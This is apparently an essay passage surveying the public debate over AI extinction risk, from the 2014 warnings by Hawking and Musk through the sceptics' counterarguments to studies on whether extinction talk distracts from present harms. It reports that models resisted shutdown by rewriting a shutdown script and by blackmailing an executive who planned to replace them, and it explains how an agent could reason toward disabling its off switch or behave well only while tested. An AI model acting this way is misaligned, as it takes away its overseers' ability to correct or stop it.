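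Hawking and colleagues argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a brain does, and that Good's intelligence explosion could follow if it did. They considered the stakes as high as they could be, yet hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. They compared this to being told that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and replying that we'll leave the lights on. This is a fair case for more research, but it does not show that catastrophe is likely or explain why such a machine would act against us. The piece also discussed autonomous weapons and economic upheaval as nearer problems.

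Retellings were cruder. An earlier version of the article had appeared online in April, and within days a blogger reposted a passage under the title *We should take Skynet seriously* (Wei). The article mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as an example of recent progress that would soon look feeble, but TechRadar's headline was *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*.

On 2 August 2014, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, an audience member asked him about AI at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) event on aeronautics. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes his reply at length. Musk said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, it was "probably that", and that he was increasingly inclined to think there should be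 some regulatory oversight. He then said, in a line that became famous, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He explained that in stories the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. He added that HAL 9000 would be like a puppy dog by comparison.

News coverage soon dropped Musk's hedges. Three days later, Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote for TIME that Musk had issued his warning "in no uncertain terms" and had called for an international regulatory framework. Musk had presented his warning as a guess and had suggested regulation "maybe at the national and international level". The demon image, which was Musk's own, also misrepresented the argument because it implied malice, which the paperclip machine lacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will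 the machines take over?* openly attributed the story's news value to Musk's public image. It compared him to Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man, and observed that when such a man worries about AI, "the world listens".

Hawking also gave his best-known warning in answer to a question, this time in a BBC interview broadcast on 2 December 2014. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and the BBC had asked about his new system, which learned how he thought and suggested his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he considered the primitive AI built so far very useful, but feared the consequences of creating something that matched or surpassed humans. He said full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow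 biological evolution, could not compete.

Hawking's warning combined Good's intelligence explosion with Turing's conclusion of 1951 and left the same gap between them, because he gave no reason why a machine that outcompetes people should also kill them. He was the most famous living scientist, so his warning hardly needed one to make the news. The news agency AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared the scenario to the "Terminator" films, which Hawking does not mention in the remarks it quotes. Many AI researchers replied that machines of this kind were far too remote to worry about.

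### A mild letter and its headlines

The researchers' own professional body had looked into the question in 2009, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a meeting at Asilomar in California. Most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. They thought more technical work was needed before anyone could judge the danger, and some worried that the meeting might cause unfounded alarm. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped organise it, described the mood to Khatchadourian as interesting but "all academic".

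Between that meeting and the next one, deep learning, a method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, suddenly broke records in recognising speech and images. Tegmark had helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and it brought AI researchers, lawyers and people who worried about superintelligence to a closed conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. These groups rarely met, and Tegmark joked that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights.

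The conference produced an open letter, which the institute announced on 11 January. Readers who had followed the news since October would have found it surprisingly dull, since it mentions neither demons nor extinction. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says that AI research is progressing steadily and that its potential benefits are huge, so it is important to study how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". The version printed in the association's magazine, Russell, Dietterich and colleagues' *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), ends by calling such research "both important and timely".

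The letter's mild wording helped it attract signatures. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed at the start. They included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind and Peter Norvig of Google, as well as Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk. More than 11,000 people eventually signed. For the first time, the leaders of the field and the people who had argued on mailing lists about the end of the world had signed the same text, though only because it left out what they disagreed about.

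Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, posted a sample of press coverage from thirteen outlets for the institute. IFLScience, a popular science website, accurately reported that the signatories wanted to keep intelligent machines from running beyond our control, but wrote in a picture caption that leading thinkers wanted us to act now "to prevent the creation of terminators".

*Popular Science*'s *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of turning a call for research into the same shrill headline, with the same doomsday proclamations from Musk and Hawking, neither of whom worked in AI. Its author had spoken to the institute and to a researcher who had contributed to the letter. Writing on the technology site Slashdot as malachiorion (2015), he said that reporters were getting the story wrong "on purpose".

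He was right about the text, but the reporters had some reason to connect the letter with extinction. The letter came with a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), whose long-term agenda included keeping control of systems much more capable than today's. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), in its report on the letter, quoted the institute's mission, "to mitigate existential risks to humanity". On 15 January, less than three months after his remark about summoning a demon, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. But the reporters were wrong to present the fears of some signatories as the message of them all.

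Editors needed pictures for stories about AI, but a badly specified goal can't be photographed. They used the metal skeleton from *The Terminator*, a shiny humanoid robot, or a human finger reaching out to a robot's in imitation of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* cites Beth Singler, an anthropologist who collected 79 examples of the last kind. The human hand was white in all 79 and male in 78. AI Myths objects to what such pictures imply about race and sex. The skeleton also suggests that AI hates people, and all these pictures suggest that AI has a body, when most of it is software running in a data centre.

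Researchers were still complaining about the Terminator films when the sixth came out in 2019. The BBC's *Why Terminator* reported that people in laboratories at Cambridge, Facebook and Amazon feared it would mislead the public about the actual dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, told the BBC that the films did not match how anyone builds AI systems, now or in the foreseeable future. He added that superintelligent AI was very far off and might be impossible. In 2023 he said he had changed his mind about how far off it was, and he became one of the most prominent scientists warning about it.

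### Campaigners make their own film

The Terminator picture was less misleading for autonomous weapons, which are designed to kill people and need neither superintelligence nor a mistaken goal to do so. In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published a second open letter, calling for a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Pattillo (2015), in *Media Coverage on Killer Robots*, listed 1,821 articles about the letter for the campaigners, and much of the attention again went to Musk and Hawking.

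The Irish Times' *A very serious issue lies behind the 'killer robots' mockery* complained that the media retold the threat "in CGI-movie terms, with a barely suppressed grin". It also suggested that campaigners sometimes encouraged this, citing the name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. US defense officials used film references too. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, recalls that in 2016 General Paul Selva, the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators".

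In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Russell, who had objected to how films portrayed AI, released a film of their own. They timed the release of *Slaughterbots*, which lasts about eight minutes, to coincide with a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It opens with a fictional product launch, where a cheerful executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone with a camera, face recognition and a few grams of explosive. The drone flies at a dummy and blows a hole in its forehead. The executive promises that a planeload of them could kill half a city, but only "the bad half". In the fake news reports that follow, unknown attackers use the drones to murder politicians and then students who had shared a political video. At the end Russell appears as himself and says the film shows what happens when people combine and miniaturise technologies they already have.

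The film used fiction to deliver a warning, and its makers had clearly thought about how such stories usually go wrong. Its drones have no minds of their own and never rebel. They do exactly what their owners want, and they are frightening because of who those owners are. Millions of people watched the film online.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He agreed that somebody could build such a drone but denied that the rest of the story followed, because it required governments to mass-produce the drones for killing civilians, terrorists to get huge numbers of them, and nobody to develop a defence. Armies were already working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, he wrote, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He thought frightening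 people with an implausible plot was a poor way to argue for a treaty.

Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied in the same magazine the next month. Their main point was that killing a million people with rifles takes an army, because someone has to carry each rifle, whereas a small group could launch a million of these drones if it could buy them. They did not believe that existing defences could cope with an attack of that size. Scharre's objections are strongest against the film's timetable, in which the drones go from a sales pitch to massacres almost at once and nobody else responds. They are weaker against the argument about scale, which does not depend on that timetable.

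## The sceptics' case against extinction warnings

Many of the people who dismissed the warnings of 2014 and 2015 were building AI themselves and expected it to change the world. They doubted that more capable AI would lead to human extinction, but not all of them doubted the same part of the argument. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn against sorting people into two camps, and the range of views among sceptics supports that warning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of the harshest critics of today's AI, yet he signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

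### Too far off to work on

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the sceptics their best-known line. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he said he doesn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the part of the comparison that people usually forget, Ng granted that Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, and that people might be dying there, but he argued that nobody could do anything useful about it yet. A year later, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted the line only as a quip about killer robots.

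Ng's reasons were technical. He pointed out in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, so the supply of labels limits it. He also told Splinter that translation systems had been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of that amount. He concluded that people must learn in some very different way that nobody had yet discovered.

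Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made the argument at greater length in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought a machine would need intentions and an understanding of people before it could be evil towards them, and that deep learning supplied neither. He considered the Roomba perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, yet it did not know that humans existed. He thought that thirty years of work would produce AI with the intentions of a lizard if we were spectacularly lucky, and that malevolent AI would most likely take centuries.

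The people giving the warnings could answer without disputing the dates. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) expected human-level AI *later* than most AI scientists did, but argued that research should begin early because the safety problem itself might take several decades to solve. On this view, the arrival date matters only relative to the time needed to prepare, which Ng had not estimated. Stuart Russell also thought the analogy was wrong, because nobody was seriously trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He compared the situation to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023).

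The argument that dangerous AI was far off has held up poorly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do most of their learning by predicting the next word of ordinary text. This needs no labels, so the shortage of labelled data that Ng described stopped mattering much. He had called learning from unlabelled data an exciting prospect, and had said that none of us can predict when a breakthrough will come. That is a good reason for modesty, but it is hard to reconcile with "hundreds of years". Similarly, Brooks called the time scale "a completely open question" in the same essay that put it at centuries.

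In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), Brooks gave an example of how people overrate machines. A program might label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park", he wrote, but have no chance of telling you the shape of a Frisbee, how far a person can throw one, or whether a three-month-old can play. Those limits lasted only a few years, and ordinary chatbots now answer all these questions. His general warning is still a good one, since a machine can do one thing brilliantly and fail at another that any person would find easier.

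### The 2016 poll

Both sides claimed that the experts agreed with them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to check. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the AAAI, the field's professional association, sent an anonymous survey for him to 193 of its fellows, people with a long record of significant work in the field, in March 2016. Eighty replied. The survey's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it.

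| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon, and on that basis he counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him.

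But Etzioni had asked the experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell pointed this out within weeks in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the poll and had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people giving the warning as evidence against it. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 and dreads it would give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2060 and welcomes it, or someone who expects it in 2500. Dafoe and Russell observed that the same figures would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable."

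They preferred a survey that Bostrom had helped to run, which did ask about outcomes. It went to the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be either "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence on the point in dispute, but weaker than they made it sound, because only 29 of the hundred replied and the 15% figure combines two very different outcomes. On average, respondents gave the catastrophic outcome a probability of about 8%.

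So the surveys hardly conflict. A researcher could consistently answer "not for a long time" in the survey about timing and "possibly very" in the one about how bad the outcome might be. The dispute arose because a headline presented an answer about timing as an answer about danger. Dafoe and Russell also used an example from physics to warn against confident dismissals. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

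Etzioni replied in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said time would settle the remaining disagreements.

The wording of later surveys also drew complaints, this time from sceptics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes an AI Impacts poll in which half of the researchers gave at least a 5% probability to AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, objected that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

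### Intelligence as many things, and intelligence without ambition

Extinction warnings usually assume that a machine can be smarter than us in roughly the way we are smarter than mice. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thought this was a myth and compared it with the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top (Kelly, 2017). Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus from stupid to clever. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everybody at arithmetic. Kelly expected AI to produce many strange kinds of mind, each better than us at some things and worse at others. Brooks (2015) raised a related worry about vocabulary in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, borrowing Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for "think" and "intelligence" because people pack so many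 meanings into them.

The best reply to Kelly is a baseball analogy in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. The article grants that playing centre field takes many separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, but every professional centre fielder beats its author at all of them and so is far better at the position. Intelligence could likewise have many dimensions, and a machine could still pass us in all of them. A reader commented below the article that we know which skills make a centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence. That is true, but the danger does not depend on a complete list. A machine would only need to beat us at the skills that decide who gets their way, which might include planning, persuasion, and finding weaknesses in computer systems.

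Kelly is more persuasive on speed. He found no evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and when he asked Ray Kurzweil for some, Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computing and complexity than the one before. If so, exponential growth in effort produces only steady progress. Kelly also coined "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. Physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and cells take days or months to respond to an experiment however fast the experimenter thinks. This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's early arithmetic, in which only thinking speed mattered, and to any takeover that requires a lot of new science in a week, but a much weaker objection to a slower takeover.

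Kelly's claim that there was no evidence of exponential progress in AI has weakened. In 2025 the research organisation METR published measurements of the longest software tasks that AI systems could complete half the time, judging length by how long a skilled person would need. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kelly had asked for evidence that AI's power was doubling at a regular interval, and these measurements provide some, though he could fairly object that they cover a narrow range of work and don't measure intelligence.

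Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, asked why even very clever machines would want to harm us. His *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself comes from somewhere else. Humans want to dominate rivals because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, he argues, but a designed machine need not share that desire. He accused the forecasters of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto computers. Etzioni made a related point in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reprints. He wrote that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a system can be very capable without deciding for itself what to do.

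The standard answer is Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, which Russell explained with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, the robot delivers the coffee 99 times in 100 by leaving its off switch alone, and every time by disabling the switch first. A robot that picks the plan most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no wish to survive or rule. Much the same reasoning applies to acquiring money, computing power and anything else useful for nearly every purpose.

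The example is sound but incomplete, because the designer could also give the robot a reason to leave the switch alone. If that reason outweighs the extra 1%, the robot will leave it alone. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said roughly this when he and Russell argued about it in 2019, and thought that only an incompetent designer would omit such safeguards. They disagree about whether designers can foresee everything that needs a safeguard, which is also the problem in Wiener's bottle factory. Many researchers have never considered this argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for it.

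Pinker went further in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book. He called the paperclip scenarios self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and an AI that can rearrange atoms but can't work out what its owners meant. He wrote that a robot told to "grab the waiter" would pick up the head waiter only in a television comedy.

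Pinker was right about the waiter, since modern chatbots rarely misread an instruction that badly. The picture of a machine ruined by taking its instructions too literally now looks dated. But Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something undermines his conclusion, because a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too. It could know that its owners would object to an action and still take it.

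Researchers have since tested this on a small scale. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sometimes rewrote the script so that it could finish, in a few runs even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. The same year Anthropic gave models from several companies access to an invented firm's email, which showed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Most of the models tried blackmail in at least some runs, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs of one version. These set-ups were artificial and designed to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down or replaced, so the results don't show that it would do the same in ordinary use. They are still an answer to Pinker's question of why a machine without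 testosterone would ever interfere with a safeguard, since the safeguard would have stopped the model from finishing its task.

Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy still holds in principle, but companies now add autonomy on purpose because customers will pay for AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Pinker wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build an AGI, although OpenAI and DeepMind had both announced that aim by then.

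### An idea that eats smart people

Maciej Cegłowski, a Polish-American web developer known for funny, bad-tempered talks about the technology industry, attacked the warnings in an October 2016 talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He began with the physicists who worked out, before the first atomic test, whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They had equations to work with, but Cegłowski thought the case for dangerous superintelligence was a string of premises that each sound reasonable to a clever person. These were that brains are physical, so machines could match them; that there is no reason to think ours are the best possible; that machines run faster; and that a smart machine could improve itself. In his view, people who accept these premises one at a time end up terrified without having looked at any facts about actual machines.

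Some of his objections challenged the premises. He argued that nobody can say exactly what increases when intelligence does, and that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control over less intelligent creatures. Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into its carrier, and the Australian army failed to defeat the emus of Western Australia in 1932 even with machine guns. He also suggested that a superintelligence might be as lazy as a very bright former roommate of his. Human minds need years of childhood among other people, so he doubted that a machine could develop a mind on its own overnight.

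He called his other objections "outside" arguments, because they concern the kind of people who hold the belief and how it affects them. He saw a movement of programmers with its own prophets, a promise of eternal life and a flattering role for programmers in saving the universe. He thought that if people in robes told you the world was about to end, you would be entitled to walk away without refuting them point by point.

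Others have criticised the method more soberly. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, blames the bold predictions in AI partly on the field's vague core assumptions. Brooks, in his 2017 essay, imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would not know the limits of what it could do and might well ask if it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thought that people who argue about AGI are in the same position. If nobody knows how a machine would work, nobody can show that there is anything it couldn't do, so the argument "can never be refuted".

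The jokes about animals are the weakest part of Cegłowski's talk. Somebody could have picked up Hawking's cat and put it in the carrier. The emus beat the soldiers, but Western Australia then paid bounties for dead emus, and hunters killed tens of thousands within a few years. The lazy roommate is a better example, because intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition. But companies train AI systems to finish tasks, and would discard one that preferred to do nothing.

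The outside arguments might help a busy person decide whether to listen, but they can't show that the belief is false. In 2016 the people who held it were mostly programmers, philosophers and donors. Since 2023 they have included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning.

The complaint about method holds up better. Experiments such as Palisade's could have come out the other way, so parts of the argument now meet Brooks's standard. But no one has found a comparable test for the later steps, in which a machine far exceeds human ability and people cannot stop it.

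### The wrong kind of machine

LeCun shared that Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but reached the opposite conclusion. *Why do Experts Disagree* gives his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as effectively zero. One reason is that he thinks language models are a dead end. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and LeCun argued that their mistakes must therefore accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer would stay on course less than 1% of the time.

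LeCun also thinks text is too poor a source of knowledge. A large model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person many thousands of years to read. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes alone, fifty times as much, and has learned from it how objects fall and what happens when you push them. He wants to build systems that learn a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave, and use it to plan. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 to start a company that does this, and in 2026 he was still arguing that language models will not reach human-level intelligence.

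The formula assumes that a model can never correct a mistake. Since late 2024 developers have trained models to work through a problem at length, check the result and try again. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with complete written proofs, enough for a gold medal. If errors accumulated without correction, proofs of that length would almost never be right. The argument about physical experience has held up better.

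Marcus argues that neural networks are good at cases close to their training data and unreliable elsewhere. He made this case at length in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), and in 2022 he published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a few months before ChatGPT came out. He thinks reliable AI will need to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In June 2025 he promoted a study by researchers at Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which found that reasoning models solved small versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi but failed completely on larger ones. Critics replied that some of the puzzles required longer answers than the models' output limits allowed, and that others had no solution. In 2026 Marcus still disputed that the best systems amounted to AGI.

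Both men have described real weaknesses in AI systems, but the systems keep improving, sometimes because developers adopt what the critics recommended. Many models now write and run ordinary computer code to check their work, which Marcus sees as support for his view.

Even if both are right about language models, that doesn't settle much about extinction. LeCun expects machines to match and surpass people eventually, by another route. The machine he wants to build has objectives and plans how to achieve them, so it is closer to Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is. He is confident it would be safe because he believes designers can build in the right objectives and guardrails. The argument that current methods won't get there is therefore about when such machines will arrive. Anyone who thinks safety research needs decades would welcome the extra time and keep working.

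### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they meant something like electricity or the internet, so they were not predicting that little would change. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can advance quickly while adoption is slow. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and how their workers did their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

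Brooks had collected similar cases in 2017. He had seen factory computers still running Windows 3.0, released in 1990, and most factories still controlled their machinery with a type of device from 1968. He inferred that superintelligence would not surprise anyone, because people would have plenty of practice dealing with merely annoying machines long before an evil superintelligence appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor based their case against extinction warnings on the difference between capability and power. They argued that an AI system can harm people on a large scale only if it has access to money, machinery or weapons, and that people decide whether to give it that access. People can restrict its permissions, monitor it, and keep a way to shut it off. A system that took its goals as literally as the paperclip machine would also fail at ordinary tasks, and its owners would notice long before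 they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor considered catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and preferred policies that make society more resilient whichever threat turns out to be real.

Narayanan and Kapoor probably make the sceptics' best argument. A more capable model would undermine Ng's or Marcus's argument but not theirs, because theirs is about what people allow the model to do.

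Its weak point is that people may allow AI to do too much. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in the summer of 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that adoption was already fast by historical standards, partly because workers used chatbots without waiting for their employers' permission. The danger he feared most could also develop inside an AI company that used its own systems to build better ones, even if hospitals and factories took forty years to adopt AI. And an AI that behaves well while its owners are testing it would pass the tests that the paperclip machine fails.

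Later that year Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, and the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their earlier work suggest. Both thought AI would remain a normal technology until something much stronger arrived. They also agreed that a strong enough AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it soon, and that nobody had solved alignment. They still disagreed about whether such a system was coming soon.

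Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why They Disagree*, where they used language models to identify the premises behind guests' conclusions in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun holds that every technical breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like writing the most complex program ever and running it for a century without a single bug, and that extinction allows no second chance.

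Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement to how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. Better models will help settle how fast it improves. Recovery is harder to test because people have recovered from every AI failure so far, as both sides would expect.

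## The case that extinction talk does harm

A second group of critics disputes the truth of extinction warnings and also objects to their effects. Many of them study harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and exploited labour. They complain that the warnings distract people from those harms, advertise the products of the companies issuing them, and express the worldview of a small and unusual group. Critics often make all three complaints in the same article, but each needs different evidence.

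### Distraction

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on the paper, published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote.

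They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted a say for the people affected, including migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

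They also argued in their reply that talk of powerful digital minds makes the software seem to blame, whereas "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Someone could accept this and still believe that the builders might cause human extinction.

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made this complaint in *Nature* in 2016, years before ChatGPT was released. The journal's editors repeated it in a June 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as calling extinction narratives "fearmongering" and "not constructive". Some industry figures agreed. Mollman (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, thought such fears drew attention away from "real risks with this technology". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said something similar. Both had a business interest in playing down the dangers of AI, though other executives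 might have one in exaggerating them.

Arvind Narayanan, who argued two years later that AI is a normal technology, took a middle position. Techdirt quotes him as calling the long-term concerns valid but "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". He also feared that exaggeration would lead companies to lock down their models, making it harder for outsiders to find security problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that poorer countries bear much of the present harm, citing misinformation in Kenya before chatbots existed.

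Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to write the argument out as premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral. In their reconstruction, extinction talk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

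Swoboda and colleagues replied that investment did surge, with generative AI funding reaching $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they argued that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They also said that more investment could pay for work on present as well as future problems, which is possible, but they did not show that this had happened.

Calling something a distraction also assumes that it matters less. If AI might kill everyone, people who think about that are not distracted, even if they have less time for biased hiring software. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to look into extinction, but it doesn't settle how much attention to give it. Whether one concern displaces the other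 is a separate question that researchers can test.

### Does one worry push out the other?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists from the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They carried out three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

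In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five articles that presented AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

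Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so in the second study they asked separately about impact and about likelihood within ten years. The third study used all three measures. If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, participants who read the extinction headlines should rate those harms lower.

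| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
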